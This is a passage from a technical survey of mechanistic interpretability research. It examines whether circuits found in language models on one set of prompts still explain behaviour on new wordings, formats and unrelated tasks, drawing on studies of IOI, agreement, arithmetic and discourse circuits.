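The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Wu and colleagues report overlaps between circuits, not correlations of this kind, and the right value depends on the model, the task and the quantity measured. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts from 4 templates would count as about 39 independent prompts, and with 0.9 they would count as between 4 and 5. A team could estimate the correlation from its own data by comparing the spread of scores within templates with the spread between them, though four templates would give a very rough estimate. The bootstrap that Méloux and colleagues recommend would have to redraw whole templates to reveal the problem, because if it redraws prompts one at a time, nearly every redraw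 would contain the same four templates.

The formula also assumes that the templates are a random sample of how people use the domain, which they never are. Researchers write short templates with one-token answers that the model gets right. They can't sample medical questions at random because no one has a list of all the ways to ask one. Even 182 effective prompts would therefore give a precise estimate only for the kind of sentence researchers like to write, and a doctor's actual question might belong to a prompt family that none of the templates covers.

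## Experiments that test one circuit on new wordings and formats

Searches on two templates can find different circuits even though either circuit would work for both. To test whether a circuit works beyond the prompts it was found on, researchers leave it unchanged and measure how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for on another set of prompts. Searching again on the new prompts would show only that the model has some circuit for them.

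Researchers can test the circuit on new prompts in two ways. They can ablate everything outside the circuit and compute its faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. Or they can leave the whole model running, replace only the circuit's activations with those from a prompt that calls for the opposite answer, and see how much the answer changes. This measures how much of the behaviour the circuit controls.

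A circuit may score low on new prompts simply because every circuit does. To account for this, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides the original circuit's faithfulness on the new prompts by that of a circuit found on those prompts. For example, if a diagnosis circuit found on sentence-completion prompts scores 0.60 on direct questions, and a circuit found on those questions scores 0.75 on them, the first circuit is 80% as faithful as the second (0.60 / 0.75).

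### A circuit that did better than its model

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small was an early subject for this kind of test. It works by dropping the repeated name, so it should fail if both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote such prompts by adding "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and called this variant DoubleIO. For a second variant, TripleIO, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the right answer the most frequent name. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model, but not on the circuit.

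The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the right name, over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The change hardly affected the original circuit's performance, but the full model did much worse. The circuit's faithfulness, defined here as its logit difference divided by the model's, rose from 0.895 to 1.285 and then to 2.586. The ideal value is 1, so a value of 2.586 means that the circuit no longer describes what the model does, rather than that it generalizes well.

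Nainani and colleagues traced the surplus to the test itself. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John". Wang and colleagues left out the paths from other words because those paths had little effect on ordinary IOI prompts. The test ablates every path outside the circuit, so on a DoubleIO prompt it cuts the path from the second "Mary", which interferes with the full model's performance. One of the S-inhibition heads, head 6 in layer 8, attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. The name movers then avoid "John" and copy "Mary". The researchers call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second occurrence of the subject, and they stress that it is a by-product of ablation and not how the model solves the task.

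Any circuit tested alone could benefit in the same way. For example, a diagnosis circuit might be found on one-symptom prompts and then tested on clinical notes that also mention the father's heartburn. If the ablation removes the path through which the heartburn affects the answer, the circuit will give the patient's actual condition, asthma, a high probability even on notes where the full model does not.

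To learn how the model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the missing paths. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" brought faithfulness on DoubleIO to 0.77, and adding another ten from the third "Mary" brought it to 0.79 on TripleIO. The new circuits kept all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, so they shared 92% and 85% of their edges with it. These percentages are less informative than they look, because the team built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. Their search over all the other heads is better evidence. It found no new name mover with a substantial effect, and the same S-inhibition heads mattered most.

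So the model seems to reuse the same heads and add inputs to them, though over a fifth of its logit difference remains unexplained. It is also only partly clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. It did far better when "Mary" came first in the sentence than when "John" did, and the researchers found a head in layer 2 that attends mostly to whichever name came first. This fits a later finding by Franco and colleagues that circuits in the same model fall into two groups according to the order of the names. Because the variants keep the original sentence and only insert others into it, they test resistance to distraction more than rewording.

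### A plural signal on its way to the verb

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tests a much smaller circuit on many more changes. The circuit handles subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers, and consists of one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. The researchers found it on prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", where the verb must agree with "guard". Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plural subjects and hardly at all to singular ones. The head, in layer 13, carries this signal to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons then raise or lower the logits of the verb forms. The researchers assembled the circuit partly by hand and do not claim that it is complete or the smallest possible.

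They tested it by swapping activations. Let $G$ be the log probability of the right verb for the base sentence minus that of the opposite form. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

where $G^b$ is the value on the base sentence, $G^s$ the value on the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ the value on the base sentence when only the circuit's activations come from the changed one. On the original template these are 3.48, −3.48 and −2.29, so the sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%. Swapping 18 neurons and a head does 83% of what changing "guard" to "guards" would do. Since the rest of the model keeps running, a distracting noun keeps its influence, and the circuit can't profit from silence elsewhere as the IOI circuit did.

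| Prompt | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Original: "The guard near the doctors" | 83% |
| Adjective on the subject: "The tall guard near the doctors" | 83% |
| Adjective on the other noun: "The guard near the tall doctors" | 86% |
| Opening word: "Apparently, the guard near the doctors" | 81% |
| Opening phrase: "At the office, the guard near the doctors" | 85% |
| Two adjectives: "The guard near the respected senior doctors" | 88% |
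| 13 new subject nouns | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | 85% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 80% |
| "The guard" | 78% |
| Adverb before the verb: "The guard near the doctors often" | 42% |

Adding "often" halves the score. After the swap, the model still slightly prefers the verb form that fits the original subject. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight final neurons may work only when the prediction directly follows a noun phrase. If so, the noun phrase must be the whole subject, because the circuit still works after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. Other neurons presumably take over after an adverb, but the team left finding them to later work.

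Before the experiment, a reader would probably have expected a relative clause to cause more trouble than one adverb. Good results on eleven wordings are therefore limited evidence that the circuit will work on a twelfth, unless researchers understand why it works where it does.

The circuit also reached 82% on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ablating it there removed 73% of the model's preference for the right verb. These sentences have a natural vocabulary, but their structure varies little. All 80 begin with "The", and nearly all continue with a noun and a preposition, as in "The origins of Imagism are" or "The budget of the film is", so they follow the original template with new words. None has an adverb like "often" before the verb, so the test could not have exposed the weakness that the synthetic prompts did.

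Another experiment took the activations from a different template. Sufficiency on the original template was 95% to 97% with activations from sentences that contain a relative clause, but only 59% with activations from the bare "The guard". Most of these structures therefore share both the signal and the components that carry it. Franco and colleagues saw a weaker form of sharing between languages, where the components were largely the same but many of the signals differed.

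The circuit is stable across wordings only for the finished model. Earlier in training, a head in layer 15 contributed most to the model's answers, and the layer-13 head later replaced it while accuracy stayed above 94%. A developer who trains a model further would have to repeat the tests, even if its answers hardly changed.

### Sums in digits and in words

"44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" are the same problem but share almost no tokens. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

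To see what a model used on a given problem, the researchers flipped its signs, so that 44 + 22 became 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answers to both versions. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributed to the preference for one answer over the other. Using the model's own answers matters because the correct ones would have pointed to neurons that could produce the right result, whether or not the model relied on them. The 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on digits formed the numeric circuit $S$. The extent to which the model used that circuit on a problem in words is its loading:

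$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i \in S} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\nabla_i M$$

Here $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(x')$ are neuron $i$'s activations on the original and the flipped problem, and $M$ is the preference, scaled to 1 on the original and 0 on the flipped one. The gradient $\nabla_i M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with neuron $i$'s activation. A loading of 0.3 would mean, roughly, that the numeric circuit accounts for 30% of the shift between the two answers.

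The numeric circuit had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian, and accuracy ranked the languages in the same order. These overlaps are low but well above the 0.005 expected from two random sets of 1%. Models with more overlap were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The Italian correlation of 0.47 was not statistically significant with 13 models. On individual problems, the median correlation between loading and a correct answer was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

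A model's accuracy was close to zero when it barely used the numeric circuit. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, but it still often failed. de Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. This is plausible if the circuit performs a necessary step, because a model that skips the step is unlikely to succeed, while one that performs it can still misread a number or make another mistake.

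Some of the asymmetry may come from how rarely the models succeeded. In Italian, the median model answered incorrectly 93% of the time. The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with samples in which exactly 80% of the answers were correct in every format. The circuit found in each format still predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. The link between circuit use and success therefore doesn't depend on low accuracy, although a correlation alone can't confirm the asymmetry.

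They also checked the link with real patching. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the numeric circuit tended to have a larger causal effect on problems the model solved than on problems it failed. But this does not establish that failing to use the circuit causes the errors. A model may have misread "cuarenta y cuatro" (44) several tokens earlier, leaving the neurons at the last token without the right input. Copying activations from the digit version into a failed Spanish problem would test this, because the answer should improve if the circuit only lacked the right input.

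The model's uncertainty about the next token also predicts errors, and it is easier to compute than loading. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variance in correctness in English and loading explained 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Loading still added information beyond uncertainty in all three languages, so it could serve as a second warning. For example, a hospital might locate a diagnosis circuit on multiple-choice questions, where its model does well, and distrust the model's answers about clinical notes when they hardly use that circuit. This would require that a single circuit handle the multiple-choice questions.

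Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looked for this kind of unity within a format. Sun scored every edge, rather than selecting a subset, by how much ablating it changes the model's loss, and used the rank correlation between the scores on two subtasks to measure how stable the circuit is. For Gemma-2 2B, Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.4, they formed a single group, but at 0.6 they split into about five. The model did not treat addition as commutative, since sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the operands changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

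A circuit should sometimes change when the input does. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, but performance held up. To interpret a difference between circuits, researchers have to know which changes in the input should matter. In medicine, "fever for two days" and "fever for two months" are close in wording, but a good model should treat them differently.

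Sun's third case involves knowledge. To judge whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, a model has to know that Cazorla plays soccer. When Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B wrote out their reasoning before answering, they became more accurate, and each model's circuits became more alike across five parts of the dataset. But the five parts were random divisions of one collection of similar statements, so comparing them amounts to measuring the variance of the circuit scores, as Sun acknowledges. The experiment doesn't test new wordings or whether the circuit for judging touchdowns also serves other questions about sport.

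### From strings of letters to written reports

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested a larger change of prompt in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their first prompts contained 200 letters, some B and some C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request for one of two words, such as "yes" or "no". Neither word was correct. They varied the proportion of Bs and looked for the attention heads through which this proportion affected the model's preference between the two words. They then ablated the same heads while the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more reports supported one state than the other. Both examples support "open", and the wording was balanced so that counting the words "open" and "closed" could not reveal the answer.

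Pythia-410M answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. Ablating eight heads chosen on the letters lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers and 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the reports themselves. Guessing would give 50%, so ablating the heads from the letter task removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance, and ablating those from the report task removed about 56%. In a second round, the drops were 7.4 points for the same model, 8.6 for Pythia-1B and 4.9 for GPT-2.

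The two tasks look very different, but both end in "yes" or "no". The heads may weigh evidence, or they may only help write one of these two words, and Li and colleagues say that their results can't separate the two explanations. Another of their experiments shows that the answer words matter. Heads chosen when the answers were "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Similarly, a circuit that transfers from cardiology to dermatology exam questions might only help choose among the letters A to D.

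Transfer was also unreliable within the letter task. Intervening on heads chosen for one arrangement of the letters sometimes worked well for another arrangement, but sometimes left the model further from the expected change than no intervention would have. Across 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words, a fixed set of heads met the researchers' standard for strong reuse in only 6%.

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, tested whether circuits found under one theory of how sentences connect also work on text labelled under another. Their model, a version of GPT-2 medium fine-tuned on the task, reads "Bob is hungry so" or "Bob is hungry but" and chooses between "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". For most kinds of connection, such as reason, result or contrast, a circuit of about 200 edges, 0.2% of the total, reached a faithfulness of around 90%. They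 found the circuits on text labelled under the Penn Discourse Treebank framework and report that the circuits generalize well to text labelled under two others, Rhetorical Structure Theory and Segmented Discourse Representation Theory.

The three frameworks define and name relations differently and use different texts, but the prompts have the same form. To build them, Miao and Kan matched each relation in the other two frameworks to one in the Penn scheme and took the alternative connectives from that scheme. Switching frameworks therefore mostly changes the content of the prompts the model sees.

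Their comparison with an unrelated circuit helps in judging any transfer score. The IOI circuit, which contains nothing specific to discourse, reached a faithfulness of about 50% on the same task, while random circuits of up to 200 edges scored near zero. Much of the 90% may therefore come from general mechanisms for choosing a continuation. If a diagnosis circuit scored 0.7 on drug interactions, a team would need to know how a circuit for capital cities scored on the same task before calling the shared part medical.

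### How circuits with few shared edges can still transfer

In Pythia-1B, one small circuit handles agreement in several sentence structures. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. The models and templates differ, so both results can be right. But even in a single model, a circuit found on one template can work well on another template whose own circuit shares few edges with it, for at least three reasons.

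Redundancy is one reason two circuits can share few edges. Suppose a model has two routes from the symptom to the diagnosis, and either is enough to produce the answer. Route A's edges score slightly higher than route B's on sentence-completion prompts and slightly lower on questions. If the circuit has room for only one route, the search returns A for sent
ence completions and B for questions. The two circuits then have no edges in common, yet each works on both kinds of prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade texts, suggests that this redundancy is more common in larger models, attributing their lower edge overlap to many equivalent pathways.

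The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on whether we compare components or edges. If two circuits use the same ten components and 15 edges each, but share only five of those edges, their overlap is 10/10 = 1 for components and 5/25 = 0.2 for edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* found component overlap well above edge overlap in all its task pairs. Component overlap can overstate how similar two circuits are, because two random circuits that each contain half of a model's components will have an overlap of about 0.33 by chance. The same head can also carry different information on different prompts.

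Finally, an overlap score counts a vital edge and a trivial one equally. For example, two circuits might each have 100 edges, ten of which produce 80% of the circuit's effect while the other 90 produce 20%. This assumes for simplicity that the effects of the edges add up. If the circuits share only the ten strong edges, they have 10 of 190 distinct edges in common, an overlap of 0.05, but the shared edges account for 80% of each circuit's effect. If they share only the 90 weak edges, the overlap is 90 of 110, or 0.82, but the shared edges account for only 20%.

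Real circuits can also overlap yet perform poorly on each other's tasks. Rai and colleagues found two variants of the same task whose circuits in Qwen2.5-7B had an overlap of 0.46. On the target variant, the circuit found on that variant had a faithfulness of 93%, while the circuit from the other variant had only 39%. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting the elements of a string overlapped more than most pairs of circuits but did worse than others on tasks they were not found on.

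Hanna and colleagues still found that overlap correlated strongly with how faithful one task's circuit was on a different task (0.86 for component overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap). Closely related tasks, such as variants of greater-than, had an edge overlap of about 0.4, much more than other pairs, so the correlation may mainly reflect the difference between related and unrelated tasks. Overlap can suggest which circuits to try on each other's prompts, but they still need to be tested.

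The experiment by de Varda and colleagues shows how measurements of overlap and effect can complement each other. Their numeric and English circuits have an overlap of 0.145, so if the circuits are the same size, they share about a quarter of their neurons. The overlap alone doesn't show whether those shared neurons matter. The loading and the patching measure effects, and they show that the numeric circuit helps to separate the problems a model solves from those it gets wrong.

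### Tasks with one short procedure

Most of these tasks have a solution that can be stated in one sentence, such as dropping the repeated name, matching the verb to the subject, or adding the digits and carrying. The agreement circuit only has to pass along whether the subject is singular or plural. Yao and colleagues found that a single direction among the 256 dimensions of the head's output carried essentially all of the head's effect. This explains why 13 new nouns made no difference. Once the early neurons have registered a plural, the rest of the circuit doesn't depend on whether the noun was "nurses" or "painters".

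A domain of facts may have no such procedure. Knowing that wheezing suggests asthma does not help anyone work out which drugs interact with warfarin, so a model has to learn the two facts separately. A circuit for the asthma fact could pass every test in the agreement table and still play no role in recalling the warfarin fact. A task with one rule does not show this difference between handling new wordings and handling new facts, because the same rule applies to every word that fits the slot.

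Even if a model retrieves both facts with the same general lookup mechanism, a circuit that covers only that mechanism would leave out the places where the model stores the medical content.

The discourse task comes closest to this situation because it has 13 kinds of connection with no common rule. Miao and Kan found a circuit of 1,000 edges for each kind and merged them step by step into more general ones. The most general circuit had 137 edges, and the more specific circuits outperformed it once they were allowed over 100 edges. Circuits for groups of related connections, with 200 to 568 edges, did almost as well as the specific ones. A medical model might likewise have circuits that each cover a family of questions, such as those about symptoms and their causes, with only a small and rather weak core common to the whole field.

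## Experiments that compare circuits across tasks

A diagnosis circuit that keeps working under every rewording could still consist of parts the model needs for any text. To rule this out, researchers have to compare what the model uses for different tasks. Early comparisons found shared parts, which researchers took as a sign that models solve related tasks in the same way. A larger comparison from 2026 found that unrelated tasks also share many parts, at least when the parts are whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

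### Two puzzles with most of their heads in common

A common complaint about early circuit research was that each circuit explained only one task. If a model handled every task in its own way, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, addressed this complaint by comparing the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium, IOI and Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

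Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and then copy a different word from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses the same components for both by using path patching, a form of activation patching in which a copied activation can affect only chosen later components. They began with the heads that act directly on the logits and worked backwards. On IOI they found the same steps as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-2 small. Colored Objects also relied on heads that detect repetition and heads that copy the answer, but three other heads steered the copying heads towards the right colour, instead of inhibition heads steering them away from a wrong answer. Together, the two circuits contained 32 heads, 25 of which (78%) belonged to both.

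GPT-2 medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

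To do this, the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the gain in accuracy is not very surprising. Intervening on the logit-lowering head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The copying heads, which the researchers did not alter, provide better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logit of the right one, as the IOI circuit predicts. The inhibition and copying heads therefore seem to work together in the same way on both tasks.

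The overlap was much lower with two other tasks. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, 4 also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit and 3 to the IOI circuit. Of the 16 components in a circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 belonged to both the Colored Objects and IOI circuits. These counts are low partly because of the method. The researchers patched only attention heads on IOI and Colored Objects, so those circuits could not contain MLP blocks, which make up nine of the 16 components in the capitals circuit. Four of its seven attention heads are shared. The model seems to use the same heads to output a recalled fact as to copy a name, but it needs other parts to find the fact, and those parts matter more for a claim about medicine.

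The sharing also became harder to see in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on one task were also in the top ten for the other. GPT-2 XL had no such overlap, although many of its heads had the same kind of function on both tasks. This fits the suggestion that larger models have more equivalent pathways.

Two other studies chose tasks that were more obviously related. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), Lan, Torr and Barez studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, three people are born in February, March and April, and the model has to supply the month for a fourth. The three tasks shared a sub-circuit. *Circuit Compositions* searched for circuits made up of individual neurons in a small transformer trained for the study on ten string-editing operations. The circuits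 for repeating the last symbol, repeating the whole string and swapping its two ends also worked well for plain copying, which is a large part of all three operations. The researchers could also merge circuits to cover more complex operations.

The researchers in all three studies expected the tasks to have something in common. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, chose Colored Objects because its strategy resembled the IOI circuit. Two tasks will share parts if the model needs those parts for everything, but researchers who expect a shared procedure may take the overlap as confirmation of one.

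### Three measurements on six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and false", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B.

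For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. They did this with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activations by a gradient modified to preserve the total contribution from layer to layer. The units were either components (234 to 1,188 per model) or single neurons in the MLP blocks (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

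The circuit for a task, $S$, then consists of the units that appear in at least half of its per-prompt circuits $C_i$. Li and Subramani's measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 17 of them are in the task circuit, that prompt contributes 0.85. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the units, almost no unit would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be close to zero.

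A unit can recur on every prompt without mattering to the answer. The researchers therefore zero-ablated the task circuit on 200 new prompts and compared the damage with that from a control, a random set of other units of the same number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control}} - \text{acc}_{S}}{\text{acc}_{\text{full}}}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, 60% without the control set, and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5.

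The last measurement is specificity. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers ablate the circuit of task $B$, then

$$\text{specificity gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose performance on addition falls by 40 percentage points when the addition circuit is removed, and by an average of 37 points when the circuit for one of the other five tasks is removed instead. The gap is only 3 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than a circuit found on another task, such as science questions.

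| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Nearly the same heads and MLP blocks appear on every prompt of a task, so component circuits are consistent. They are not specific to the task, because removing them harms other tasks about as much as it harms that one. Neuron circuits are specific, since removing a task's neurons hurts that task far more than removing another task's neurons does. However, those neurons make up only about 4% of what the method finds on a typical prompt, so the circuits are not consistent. Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation and got the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

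The component result is the more damaging one for a claim about a whole domain. A team could collect medical prompts in many wordings, find the same 24 components on nearly all of them, and see the model's medical answers collapse when it ablates those components. The same would be true of Li and Subramani's circuits, and it would not show that the 24 components have anything to do with medicine, because they might be just as necessary for adding 47 and 63.

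The circuit in the neuron result covers 4% of what the method finds on each prompt. It may fairly describe what medical questions have in common, but it leaves out most of what the model does to answer any one of them.

### How much of the model a circuit removes

One difference between component circuits and neuron circuits is their size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit under EAP-IG contains 24 of them and no attention heads. Ablating this circuit switches off 92% of the model's MLP neurons. The average neuron circuit in the same model has 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. A model is very unlikely to still answer science questions without 24 of its 26 MLP blocks, whatever those blocks normally do.

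Two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22 of them, so their overlap is at least 0.85. In the two Gemma models, overlap between circuits for different tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and EAP-IG returned identical circuits for IOI and true-or-false expressions. This match is better evidence of how EAP-IG ranks large units against small ones than of how Gemma does either task.

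Large circuits distort the other measurements too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none outside the circuit for a matched control, so the necessity of such a circuit is probably overstated. The specificity gap can also mislead, because accuracy can't fall much below chance. Two circuits that both reduce the model to guessing will produce a gap of about zero, even if one is more closely tied to the task.

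Smaller circuits are somewhat more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components on each prompt, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they enlarged the neuron circuits by keeping the top 30% on each prompt, the gaps shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. Coverage and specificity conflict, as expected, so a team should report the gap at several circuit sizes.

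RelP avoids some of these difficulties because its component circuits contain more attention heads and overlap less. It produced gaps of about 13 points in the Gemma models, but the gap was close to zero in the other three models. However, its component circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, which means that removing one harmed its own task little more than removing a random circuit did. This makes their specificity hard to test.

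The two methods also find different circuits for the same task. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23 when the task was the same. Circuits from EAP-IG alone had an average overlap of 0.56 across two different tasks, such as addition and science questions. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more, on average, than changing the task. If two teams published circuits for cardiology and dermatology, the differences between the circuits could come entirely from the teams' methods.

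### The parts common to all six tasks

Some of the overlap between circuits reflects general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where these heads attended from the last token of 16 prompts per task.

Head 10 in layer 4 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which contains no information about the task; researchers call such a head an attention sink. Head 18 in layer 15 sent 74% to the body of the prompt and concentrated on whatever mattered for the task: digits in addition, "true" and "false" in the logical expressions, and names in IOI. Head 21 in layer 9 divided its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attended to the answer labels more than most heads do. On medical prompts, head 18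 might well attend to symptoms, and a researcher who had seen only those prompts could easily describe it as a symptom head.

Li and Subramani left the 14 MLP blocks for later work. They suggest that these blocks have general functions, such as storing facts and turning tokens into more useful representations. But each MLP block in these models contains thousands of neurons, so it can also do quite different things for different tasks. A medical question might depend on 50 neurons in a block and a geography question on 50 others. The overlap between the two questions would then be 1 if measured by block and 0 if measured by neuron.

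Even single neurons can be shared in this way. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing each feature as a direction across many neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Setting the first neuron to zero erases one feature and distorts the other two. If the features stand for asthma, Paris and plural nouns, all three tasks depend on the first neuron, though they have no procedure in common. So even if no head or block is specific to medicine, the model may still have a medical mechanism that is too fine-grained to isolate by studying whole heads and blocks.

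Li and Subramani also tried to find the task-specific part of a circuit by subtraction. For each pair of tasks, they took only the components that appeared on every prompt, divided them into those shared by both circuits and those exclusive to one, and ablated each set. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the components' own task, and for IOI, CopyColors and the logical expressions it did little more damage than ablating random components. Subtracting a circuit for geography from a circuit for medicine would therefore not reliably isolate the components specific to medicine.

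### Where addition and IOI break the pattern

Addition was the only task with clearly specific components. Ablating the components that its circuit did not share with the other task cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition but by only 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic may be unusual in having dedicated components, or the other tasks may have more in common, since five of the six involve reading a sentence or an expression in words. Either way, components can pass this test of specificity, so its design did not guarantee the failures on other tasks.

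Unlike the other neuron circuits, the IOI circuit could be ablated without changing accuracy. This isn't very surprising, because Wang and colleagues traced IOI mainly to attention heads, which a circuit made only of MLP neurons can't include. A neuron circuit for a medical task could similarly miss the heads that carry information about a symptom to the end of the prompt.

Accuracy on the logical expressions also changed little in many cases, but it could not have fallen much. Guessing gives 50%, and four of the five models answered between 57% and 72% correctly.

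Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognizable thing. On IOI, 256 features recurred on at least half of the prompts, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each prompt made the right name much less probable. They conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ from one prompt to the next.

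If the same holds for medical prompts, keeping only the circuit parts that recur across prompts of the form "The patient has [symptom], so the diagnosis is" would tend to keep the parts that process the sentence frame and drop those that carry medical knowledge. The researcher uses the same frame in every prompt, whereas asthma, reflux and migraine each need their own features. How consistently a part appears would then be a poor guide to whether it carries domain knowledge.

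### Features instead of neurons

Many researchers hoped that features would be both consistent and specific, so that a feature for "respiratory disease", for example, might appear on every question about asthma and on none about geography. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model Li and Subramani tested in this way, mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse of components was 91% to 100% on every task. Ablating a task's own features reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's features, by an average of 28.3% of baseline accuracy. The gap for neurons was nearly the same (29.7%).

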